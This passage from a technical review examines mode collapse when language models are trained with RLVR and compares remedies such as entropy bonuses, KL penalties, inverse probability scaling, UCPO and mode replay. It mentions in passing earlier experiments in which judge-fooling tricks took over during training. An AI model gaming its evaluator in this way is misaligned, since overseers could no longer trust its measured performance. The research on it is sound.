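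The decline is common but not universal. In a separate test on six mathematics benchmarks, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four and raised it slightly on two. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on grade-school mathematics problems. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model trained with GRPO did worse than its base model on both pass@16 and pass@32.

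Ba and colleagues also trained models with evolution strategies, which make random changes to copies of a model's parameters, test each copy and move the model towards the changes that earned more reward. With the same reward as GRPO and about the same amount of computation, this method raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the base model's. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily lower pass@k. But GRPO improved pass@1 by more, so part of the difference between the methods' results may reflect how far each had moved the policy.

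Pass@k doesn't count the modes within a problem, so a fall in it is only indirect evidence of mode collapse. Mode collapse could still lower pass@k. If training makes one method dominant across all problems, the model may no longer solve those that need a rarer method. The benchmarks behind these figures don't record methods, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

### Lost ability or too much training?

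Yuan and colleagues trace the best-known interpretation to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, who took the decline in pass@k as evidence that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do. On this view, training makes the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve and unable to solve others.

Yuan and colleagues instead blame overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on a problem when this can no longer improve the measure of interest. For pass@256 that point comes very early. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is

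1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.9999999999999986.

Further training can raise the success rate from 12.5% towards 100%, but pass@256 has almost no room left to improve. Each update can still concentrate the policy on the answers it already gives most often. In the standard run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it already solved almost every time.

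The researchers tested this account by training four versions of the model, which updated only on problems with exactly zero, one, four and eight correct answers out of eight, respectively. The version trained on problems with no observed correct answers finished with a higher pass@256 than the base model on two difficult benchmarks. Pass@256 tended to fall further as the number of correct answers observed per training problem increased.

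This is good evidence that the decline is avoidable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of problems. When all eight answers are wrong, the update can only make wrong answers less likely, so the successful version never reinforced a correct answer. This removed the feedback that favours frequent solutions. (Standard GRPO gives such groups no update, so the experiment needed a fixed penalty for wrong answers.) Training on the other problems using only their wrong answers would help to separate the effect of problem choice from the effect of never reinforcing correct answers.

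Stopping training early also preserved much of the original pass@256, as the table shows for a policy-gradient method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
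| 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |

On OlympiadBench, the first five epochs brought most of the gain in pass@1 and less than a quarter of the loss in pass@256.

Across three benchmarks with 976 problems, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and failed every attempt on the other 265. After 20 epochs of standard training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

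Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's true success rate hasn't changed and the model gives one correct answer across the two tests, that answer is equally likely to fall in either test. If it gives five correct answers, all five fall in the later test only about 3% of the time. The losses are much better established than the gains, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training, while only three of the 38 newly solved problems had that many after it.

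Yuan and colleagues are right that a lower average pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, and their restricted training shows that RLVR can raise pass@256. But standard training did narrow the model, which lost four times as many problems as it gained. They ran each method once, on one set of training problems, with models of about seven billion parameters. Their proposed training method gives most weight to problems with few or no observed successes. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, with some loss in pass@1.

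### When accuracy crashes

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a more drastic failure, in which accuracy rises for a while and then suddenly drops. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, with its variants DAPO and GSPO, and with GRPO plus either of two penalties for drifting from a reference model. Accuracy on problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition eventually crashed with all of these baseline methods.

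They attribute the crashes to a loss of strategies, which they define by how answers respond to training instead of by what the answers contain. For each pair of answers, they calculate the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. As in the work on interference described earlier, a positive value means that reinforcing one answer also makes the other more likely. Two answers belong to the same strategy if their dot product is positive and they respond in nearly the same way to updates from all the other sampled answers. (A further condition makes sure that the groups don't overlap.)

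These groups are somewhat related to what people would call methods. Another language model sorted correct answers to MATH-500 problems by method, and pairs of answers that used the same method had much more strongly aligned gradients than pairs that used different methods.

Their explanation combines two theorems. The first shows that, as long as accuracy stays above 0% and below 100%, training soon concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, with high probability. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. If N is the number of test problems, m the smallest number of strategies available for any of them, and P the accuracy, then the number of strategies across the whole test must be at least proportional to

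m × N^(P − γ).

γ is an upper bound on how often an answer produced for one problem would be correct for another, and the theorem requires it to be small. Huang and colleagues argue that training keeps reducing the number of strategies the model uses until it can no longer sustain its accuracy.

The first proof makes strong assumptions. It treats the advantages and the relations between gradients as almost constant while the shares of the strategies change. But for equally rewarded answers, advantages shrink as the policy succeeds more often, which slows the drift considerably in the simple models described earlier. The proof also assumes that different strategies almost always differ in "fitness", a measure of how strongly training on the whole data set reinforces them. The second theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so it gains only weak support from the researchers'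 finding that all the models they checked, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfied the bound.

The two theorems also leave a gap, because the first concerns the strategies for one problem, while the second counts strategies across the whole test. A model that always gives the same correct solution to each problem has no variety within any problem, but its accuracy is perfect. Huang and colleagues connect the theorems by arguing that reducing m strategies to one removes more entropy than a model can lose while staying accurate. That may hold under their assumptions, but it isn't true of policies in general.

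### Does losing strategies cause the crash?

Directly tracking the share of each strategy is impractical during training, so Huang and colleagues use a warning index. For a group of G answers, let vᵢ be the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is

|v₁ + v₂ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + … + |v_G|²).

The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G, the number of answers, if they are all identical. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level in models that had not yet gone through RLVR. With 16 answers and gradients of equal length, this threshold corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009 between gradients. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training, then rose sharply before accuracy crashed.

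A rise in the index before a crash doesn't necessarily mean that concentration caused the crash, because the index would also rise if the model began to produce similar faulty text for some other reason. Huang and colleagues note that concentration need not lead to a crash on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With only four possible answers, γ is close to 1 and their second theorem doesn't apply.

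Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They prompted the model to try several strategies for each problem and added a penalty when some strategies grew much faster than others. This combination, called Mesh Learning, kept the index low and accuracy stable, while the prompts alone brought little or no improvement. The penalty therefore matters, but it may stabilise training in ways other than preserving strategies. A useful control would apply the same penalty to randomly grouped answers. If that also prevented the crashes, preserving strategies would not be the explanation.

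D'Aliberti and colleagues found that a model can stay accurate with almost no variety. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the algebra task with MaxRL. Its pass@8 rose from 23% to 37% after 576 updates, then fell to zero by update 960 and never recovered. A matching run that also rehearsed stored correct solutions ended at 74%, although its PCMD was only 0.017. Rehearsal seems to have prevented the drop to zero by preserving correct answers, not by keeping several modes in regular use. The result is evidence against any general claim that accuracy requires variety within each problem, but it comes from one run of each kind, and a mode in ModeBench isn't the same as a strategy defined by gradients.

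Huang and colleagues show that crashes occur under several training methods, that the answers' gradients become more similar before a crash, and that one intervention on strategies prevents the crashes. The loss of strategies is a plausible cause of the crashes, but their results don't rule out that something else causes both.

### Does the early leader win?

To show that the mode that leads early in training comes to dominate, a study has to identify the modes at the start and track each one through training. Most of these studies don't do this. Yuan and colleagues track individual problems but not the different solutions to each one. Ba and colleagues track entropy and pass@k, and Huang and colleagues track gradient similarity.

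D'Aliberti and colleagues show the solutions that a three-billion-parameter model gave to one graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, pooling eight answers from each of four runs at each stage of training. With Dr. GRPO, one solution came to dominate the pool. Most of the runs must therefore have settled on the same solution, which suggests that its head start in the shared initial model mattered more than chance. But this is a single example, chosen by the researchers as an illustration.

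They also prove that, under both Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a correct mode that starts with more probability than the others eventually ends up with all of it. Like the earlier analysis of exact updates, the proof assumes separate logits, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a trained language model.

When modes share parameters, a policy may settle on a mode that was not the most common at first on a given problem. In the theory by Huang and colleagues, a strategy becomes more likely on one problem when the same behaviour succeeds on others. A general method such as brute-force calculation could therefore displace a specialised method that was initially more common on that problem.

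The clearest measurements of early leaders in language models come from the experiments described earlier on rewarded words and judge-fooling tricks, where initial frequency, or frequency multiplied by acceptance rate, largely predicted which behaviour took over first. ModeBench could provide a similar test for correct solutions. It evaluated models every half pass through the training data, so its results could be used to check how often each problem's most common mode at the start was still the most common at the end, and whether different random seeds ended with the same most common mode.

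## Changing the objective so that several behaviours are optimal

A policy earns no extra expected reward for keeping a second solution. Several methods therefore change the objective, or the reward in it, so that the optimal policy uses more than one. They differ in how that policy divides its probability among solutions and in how strongly training pushes towards that division.

### The entropy bonus

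The oldest of these methods is the entropy bonus mentioned earlier, whose strength τ is called the temperature. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't raise the sum of reward and bonus, so rᵢ − τ ln pᵢ must be the same for every outcome. This makes pᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ).

In the three-step corridor with τ = 0.2, each successful path is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as each failed one. The optimal policy succeeds 98% of the time and splits its successes evenly between the two ends. If the left end were worth 0.9 instead of 1, it would still get 38% of the successes.

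Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic add the bonus at every step of an episode. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with a soft maximum, τ ln(exp(Q₁/τ) + exp(Q₂/τ) + …). Two actions worth 1 each give a soft maximum of 1 + τ ln 2, so a state with two good options is worth slightly more than a state with one.

The bonus changes where training ends, but a small bonus has little effect during training. In the earlier example, two equally good successes started at 30% and 20%, and their log-ratio grew at a rate of 0.05. With the bonus at temperature τ, the ordinary exact gradient changes that rate to 0.05 − 0.064τ. Only a temperature above about 0.79 would stop the drift at that point, and at that temperature the optimal policy would fail 12% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the split becomes more uneven at first and recovers later. Once failures have vanished, returning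 from 95/5 to 60/40 takes about 700 units of time, whereas reaching 99% success from the start took 66.

### Variety among failures and wordings

Entropy also rewards variety among wrong answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers and a million wrong ones. With τ = 0.1, each correct answer is 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but the optimal policy still answers correctly only 4% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.05 raises this to 99.9%, but it also halves the strength with which the entropy term pushes the two correct answers towards equal probability. A language model can write far more than a million wrong texts, so τ must be much lower still.

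Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right answers to the same questions for all 12 models, and clearly higher for 10. A bonus on token entropy is therefore likely to preserve uncertainty more in wrong answers than in right ones. One training method in their study drove token entropy almost to zero early on, yet the two models trained with it kept 84% and 86% of their original effective number of solution strategies.

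When Lochab and colleagues added an entropy bonus to GRPO, average pass@64 rose by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points in three models. They also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that didn't appear in other correct answers to the same problem. The bonus lowered this share from 0.182 to 0.154.

An entropy bonus on complete outputs makes all successful outputs equally likely, so a solution that the model can write in 35 ways gets five times the probability of one it can write in 7 ways. Sinha and colleagues tested this case on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An even spread over paths would send 83% of episodes to the first destination. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early but eventually went to the first almost 100% of the time, so the bonus was too weak to maintain even that uneven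 split.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the model that training started from. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from the current policy π. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for answers that the reference policy finds likely. The optimal policy is

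π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy gives them the same ratio as the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds of the better answer over the other are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference policy can produce keeps a non-zero probability. But an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will almost never be sampled. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that common settings make the optimal policy itself nearly single-mode, so even perfect training would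 produce little variety. This happens when β is small and rewards vary, or when rewards are equal but the reference policy strongly prefers one answer.

The argument is convincing for unequal rewards, where the value of β determines whether the policy favours a familiar answer or a better one. In one of their simulations, a mode with a reward of 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy as a mode with a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives more probability to the familiar mode when β is above 0.132 and to the better one when β is below it.

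When two behaviours earn equal rewards, the penalty for departing from the reference policy preserves that policy's split between them. If the reference policy splits 60/40, so does the optimal policy, whereas the ordinary gradient would leave a less even split. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong for this case if collapse means losing modes during training.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimal policy under this penalty would still write both numbers unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, so drift during training probably contributed to the collapse.

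### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes all answers in a batch whose reward is above a chosen threshold and picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

The added term cancels π_ref(y) in the formula for the optimum, so every good answer has the same probability. The change in reward is small. If the reference policy favours one correct answer over another by 95 to 5 and β = 0.01, the rarer one earns 1.029 instead of 1.

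On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often without losing accuracy. On open-ended questions, the better of two MARA versions averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. But a measure based on differences in meaning fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 after training with either GRPO or that version of MARA. MARA equalises the probabilities of complete texts, so a solution that can be worded in many ways keeps its advantage.

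*SAGE* changes the reference policy instead of the reward. Where the model is uncertain between several ways to continue, it adjusts the reference policy to favour the neglected ones. In the formula, the reference policy determines the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so adjusting it changes those probabilities.

Many training programs don't optimise the penalty as written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine programs that estimate the divergence from sampled answers and add the estimate to the training loss, as GRPO does. Differentiating this estimate ignores that changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. For one simple, common estimator, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. GRPO's estimator gives a biased gradient, but it was stable in their tests. Subtracting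 the simple estimate from the reward instead gives the correct gradient, and models trained this way did better on mathematics and on other subjects. The formula for the optimum therefore only roughly describes what many training runs optimise.

### Other divergences

The usual penalty averages over answers from the current policy, so answers the policy has stopped giving contribute little to it. The forward KL divergence averages ln(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over answers from the reference policy, so it becomes large if the policy stops giving any of them.

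GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty too. Each answer's probability is β × π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.01. The worse answer then has a probability of about 5% under the forward penalty, compared with 0.005% under the usual one. When rewards are equal, both penalties keep the reference policy's ratio, so neither makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

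Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, judge the forward penalty more favourably. In their tests, models trained with the usual penalty or none could afterwards solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples several answers to each question from the starting model and separates the questions it nearly always gets right from the rest. Training then maximises reward on the harder questions without any penalty. On the easy ones it minimises only a divergence from the starting model, either forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. In experiments on mathematics and database queries with models of up to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO.

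These results don't contradict the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, because DPH-RL never applies the reward and the penalty to the same question. Minimising forward KL on stored answers trains the model on those answers again, so this rehearsal may explain the gains just as well as the choice of divergence does. DPH-RL also stores only one answer per easy question, so although it can preserve variety across questions, it can't show the model how to divide its probability between two solutions to the same question.

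*Beyond Mode Collapse* also relies on forward KL. It builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers and trains the policy to match it.

### Making probability proportional to reward

Another possible ideal is a policy that produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. If two outcomes had rewards of 1 and 0.9 and all failures had a reward of 0, the policy would produce the two outcomes about 53% and 47% of the time and would never fail.

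Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn such a policy by treating probability like water that enters at the start and divides at every choice. Training adjusts the flows until each intermediate state passes on as much as it receives, and each finished object receives an amount equal to its reward. An agent that chooses each branch with probability proportional to its flow then reaches each object with probability proportional to its reward, however many paths lead there. FlowRL adapts this idea to reasoning in language models. Sinha and colleagues point out that flow-based methods usually need a specialised objective, extra networks or a learned normalising constant.

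Their alternative, inverse probability scaling (IPS), keeps the ordinary policy gradient and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The ordinary gradient changes logit i at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). Replacing each reward with rᵢ/pᵢ turns J into the plain sum of all rewards, R = r₁ + r₂ + …, and the rate becomes

rᵢ − pᵢR.

It is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, which is the proportional policy. In the example that starts with the two successes at 30% and 20% and failure at 50%, the logits of the successes now rise at 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so the rarer success gains on the other.

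The gradient calculation has to treat the divisor pᵢ as a constant. The average scaled reward is R for every policy that gives each outcome some probability, so its true gradient is zero. With the divisor held constant, IPS follows the gradient of r₁ ln p₁ + r₂ ln p₂ + …. The only local maximum of this function is the proportional policy, so exact updates with small enough steps lead there from any start.

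### Inverse scaling in a group of samples

The exact probability of an outcome isn't available to the program, so IPS-GRPO estimates it as the outcome's share of the sampled group. Suppose a group of eight answers contains five copies of mode A, two of mode B and one failure. Each copy of A then earns a reward of 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6, and each copy of B earns 1 ÷ (2/8) = 4.

| Answer | Copies | Reward minus group average, GRPO | Scaled reward | Scaled reward minus group average |
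|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 5 | +0.125 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Mode B | 2 | +0.125 | 4 | +2 |
| Failure | 1 | −0.875 | 0 | −2 |

Both methods then divide by the standard deviation. GRPO favours A, which has more copies, while IPS-GRPO makes A less likely and B more likely. When all eight answers are right, GRPO makes no update, but IPS-GRPO still corrects an uneven split.

On the grid with 35 paths to one destination and 7 to the other, IPS-GRPO reached both destinations at similar frequencies but used only a few of the paths to each. Sinha and colleagues then trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known list of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers found in each trained model's samples.

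| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large and hold on average over five random seeds. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling. Results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% without a clear pattern, and even the lowest was slightly better than GRPO's. FlowRL's poor results are surprising because its objective also rewards variety. They may be due more to how it trained on these tasks than to the objective.

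The evidence from drug discovery is harder to interpret. Within a fixed number of evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 unique high-reward molecules on one task, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. On a second task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found one, but much of that gap is probably due to an unusually weak run of REINVENT. In this experiment, by Sinha and colleagues, REINVENT had found just one molecule after 5,000 evaluations. When GX-Chen and colleagues used the same two reward functions, it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules on the second task.

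### When outcomes can't be counted

IPS has an effect only if some outcomes repeat within a group. If all 16 answers in a group are different texts and each counts as its own outcome, each has a share of 1/16. IPS then multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. To prevent this, someone has to supply a rule for which texts count as the same outcome.

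Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace counting with distance. Their method, DARS, represents each outcome as a point and divides its reward by the local density

ρᵢ = sum over j of exp(−dᵢⱼ²/(2h²)),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between outcomes i and j in the group, and h sets how close two outcomes must be to count as similar. Identical outcomes add 1 each and distant ones add almost nothing, so the density is close to a count when outcomes form tight, well-separated clusters. If h is extremely small or extremely large, all densities are equal and DARS reduces to GRPO.

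In a test on a square with four equally high reward peaks, GRPO sent every episode to one peak. DARS divided its episodes among the four peaks 25%, 25%, 26% and 24%, and a GFlowNet divided them 32%, 19%, 29% and 21%.

GRPO earned an average reward of 6.96, compared with 4.59 for DARS and 3.44 for the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's lower reward comes mostly from its target rather than from poor training. Even exact proportional sampling would average only 3.54, against a maximum of about 7.07, because each peak is bell-shaped and many samples fall on its slopes. A policy that visited only the four summits would keep almost the full reward and all four modes, but it wouldn't sample in proportion to reward.

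Shekhawat and colleagues also used DARS to train language models that rewrite prompts for an image generator. They report that the resulting images were more varied and still matched the original request well. What counts as variety here depends on the program that measures distances between images.

### When mediocre outcomes are numerous

A policy with a proportional target also rarely picks the best outcome when many poor outcomes each earn a little reward. If one excellent outcome earns 1 and a thousand poor ones earn 0.1 each, the rewards add up to 101. The policy then picks the excellent outcome only about 1% of the time and earns about 0.11 on average.

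Raising rewards to a power before scaling them increases the policy's average reward. Cubing them gives each mediocre outcome a weight of 0.001, so all thousand together weigh as much as the excellent one. The policy then picks the excellent outcome half the time, and its average reward is 0.55. A higher power raises the average further, but it also amplifies small differences between good outcomes more.

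Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy maximizes expected reward, but it does change a target that sets each answer's probability in proportion to its reward. For example, a small reward for correct formatting would permanently give every well-formatted wrong answer some probability. IPS suits tasks where failures earn exactly 0 and all successes are worth keeping.

### Penalising an uneven split among correct answers

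Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, separates success from variety. With P for the success rate and q for the shares of the m correct answers, its objective is

ln P − λ × KL(u, q),

where u gives each correct answer a share of 1/m and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL(u, q) is 0 for a 50/50 split and 0.83 for 95/5. Failures don't appear in this term, so the policy can't earn credit by varying its mistakes. The only optimum always succeeds and uses every correct answer equally.

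UCPO gives unlikely correct answers more of the credit when it estimates the gradient. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, and the model assigns one 19 times the probability of the other. With λ = 0.5, the more likely answer gets 27.5% of the credit and the less likely one gets 72.5%, instead of half each.

However, the UCPO algorithm is weaker than its objective. With separate logits, exact updates on the objective would start to even out the split between two equally good answers once the success rate passed 1 − λ. But the algorithm only redistributes the advantage that GRPO gives to correct answers, so the average drift between the two answers is 1 − λ times GRPO's. This slows the drift without reversing it. When a group contains only correct answers, there is no advantage to redistribute, so UCPO, like GRPO, makes no update.

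UCPO also doesn't identify which answers share a method, so it treats an improbable text as a neglected solution even if the text is just an odd wording of the usual one.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64.

| Method | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | DeepSeek distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
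|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | 41.6% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 31.4% / 69.0% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 40.1% / 75.5% | 46.4% / 83.1% | 32.1% / 72.4% |
| Pass@k training | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

UCPO has the highest pass@64 for all three models, though it leads the best alternative by less than one point each time. Its main advantage is that it loses less pass@1 than most methods with a similar pass@64. The paper highlights the distilled 7B model's pass@64 on the 2024 AIME competition, which was 80% with UCPO and 70% with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 30. UCPO also raised the share of expressions unique to one correct answer from 0.182 to 0.215, which suggests that the answers differed in their mathematics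 and not just in wording.

### Scoring a set of answers together

Pass@k training rewards the model when at least one of k answers is right. For a single question, pass@k depends only on the success rate P, so it doesn't reward using different methods in itself. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − P)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time.

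Pass@k training therefore moves training effort to difficult questions and nearly stops updating the rest, so any drift on easier questions also slows down. It doesn't favour a second solution to the same question. Its pass@1 in the table is 5 to 7 points below GRPO's because raising a success rate from 50% to 100% earns little extra reward.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards variety within a set of attempts. It multiplies the set's average reward by the fraction of attempts that are distinct, or by 0 if all are the same. A set of four successes scores 0 if they are identical, 0.5 if they cover two modes, and 1 if they cover four. Every attempt in a set gets the same advantage, so a new but unsuccessful attempt also becomes more likely if it appears in a high-scoring set.

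This can help an agent explore, but it can also preserve failures. If a task has only two modes, four successes score at most 0.5. Replacing one of them with a failure can give three distinct attempts and an average reward of 0.75, which scores 0.56. The set should therefore be no larger than the number of solutions one hopes to find.

Hamid and colleagues built the objective into PPO and trained agents that had already learned from demonstrations in small worlds of connected rooms. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. When the task was to reach a named object, the new method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary PPO and 73% for a simpler policy-gradient method. When the researchers moved the starting point to another room, the success rates fell to 61%, 21% and 41%, respectively. In a separate test, which involved finding triangles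 in a hidden graph, the method produced fewer valid triangles than PPO (77 against 84) but more distinct ones (76 against 48).

Their algorithm returns to intermediate states and makes several attempts from each, so it needs an environment that can restore those states and uses a lot of computation.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Ideal policy | What it needs to know about modes | Measured effect on accuracy or reward |
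|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Equally rewarded outputs are equally likely | Nothing | Pass@1 2.7 points lower to 0.6 higher than GRPO |
| KL penalty | Equally rewarded outputs keep the reference policy's ratio | Nothing | Depends on β and the estimator |
| MARA | All outputs above a reward threshold are equally likely | Nothing | No loss on the task with two numbers |
| IPS | Outcomes are proportional to reward | Which outputs count as the same outcome | HypoSpace results measure coverage only |
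| DARS | Density is proportional to reward | How far apart two outcomes are | Average reward of 4.59, against 6.96 for GRPO |
| UCPO | All correct outputs are equally likely | Nothing | Pass@1 2.0 points lower to 0.2 higher than GRPO |
| Pass@k training | At least one success in k attempts | Nothing | Pass@1 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than GRPO |
| Polychromic objective | Sets of attempts are successful and varied | Whether two attempts differ | Higher success in the room worlds, fewer valid triangles |

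Only the entropy bonus, UCPO and pass@k training were tested on the same models and problems, so the other figures can't be used to rank the methods. The methods that need no information about modes are the easiest to use, but they either treat every text as its own solution or don't distinguish between solutions at all. When a program can label each solution, as in graph colouring, IPS is better because it directly controls the split between modes. No such program exists for mathematical proofs, so UCPO is a reasonable substitute there if a small loss of single-attempt accuracy is acceptable.

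Timing also matters because these corrections mostly act on answers that the policy still produces. If one copy of mode B appears among 15 copies of mode A, IPS scales B's reward to 16 and the reward for each copy of A to about 1.07, so B can recover quickly. If B never appears, IPS has no reward for B to scale up. A developer who wants to keep several modes should change the objective at the start of training, before any of them becomes rare.

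## Keeping behaviours alive with memory, separate policies and diversity rewards

Changing the reward can reinforce a rare solution only while the policy still produces it. Some methods avoid this problem by storing the solution. Others give each behaviour its own policy, so the behaviours no longer compete for the same probability.

### Replaying one example of each solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose mode replay, which keeps a small memory of correct answers for each training problem. They call the method Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL. Each update has four steps:

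1. The model samples 16 new answers to a problem, and a program labels each one as a failure or with its mode.
2. If a mode is new for that problem, the algorithm stores one answer that uses it. Later answers with the same mode don't change the memory, which holds up to 16 modes per problem and never discards any.
3. The new answers produce the usual Dr. GRPO or MaxRL update.
4. The algorithm moves to the next problem in a fixed rotation that has stored answers, and raises the probability of all of them. Each stored answer has the same weight, whatever its length.

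If the model has coloured a map one way a thousand times and another way once, the memory holds one example of each, and the fourth step trains the model equally on both. The model keeps training on the second colouring even if it never samples it again.

### How replay works against the drift

With separate logits and k stored modes, replay changes the logit of a stored mode with probability p at the rate

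λ(1/k − p),

where λ is the strength of replay. With two stored modes at 95% and 5%, replay lowers the first logit at a rate of 0.45λ and raises the second at the same rate. If the second mode falls to 0.1%, the upward push grows to almost 0.5λ. The ordinary gradient does the opposite, because it multiplies each mode's reinforcement by its probability.

Let κ be the strength of the ordinary update and J the success rate. Adding the two effects, the log-ratio of two stored modes A and B changes at the rate

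(p_A − p_B) × [κ(1 − J) − λ].

Replay therefore starts to even out the split once the failure rate falls below λ/κ. With the paper's settings for Re:Dr, that ratio is 1/160, so the success rate would have to exceed 99.4%. The measured gains are much larger than this suggests, perhaps because a network's updates carry over from one problem to another.

d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that replay keeps the probability of every stored mode above some positive minimum. The proof assumes separate logits, exact average updates with very small steps, a constant replay strength and a memory that no longer changes. It leaves out the optimiser and the usual limits on the size of updates. The guaranteed minimum can also be absurdly small. For two stored modes that start at 30% and 20%, the paper's settings give about 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

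The same equations lead to a much better result in the long run. Once failures have vanished, the probabilities of the stored modes stop changing only when they are all equal. But correct modes outside the memory then lose probability until they disappear. This could matter on the Python task, where a problem has 229 known modes on average and the memory holds at most 16.

### What replay achieved

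Across the five ModeBench tasks, Re:Max and Re:Dr had higher average pass@8 and PCMD than eight other training methods, including UCPO. The strongest competitor on diversity was GAPO, which gives more reward to correct answers whose mode is rare in the current group. It raised average PCMD by 0.225 over Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.320 for Re:Max, and it did best on meal planning. The comparison used only the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the researchers didn't tune the competing methods for these tasks.

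Two further tests separate the benefit of remembering successes from the benefit of weighting modes equally. One used RLEP-Dr, which replays past successes in proportion to how often they occurred. The other used a version of Re:Dr that stores only the first mode found for each problem.

| Training method | Average pass@8 | Average PCMD |
|---|---|---|
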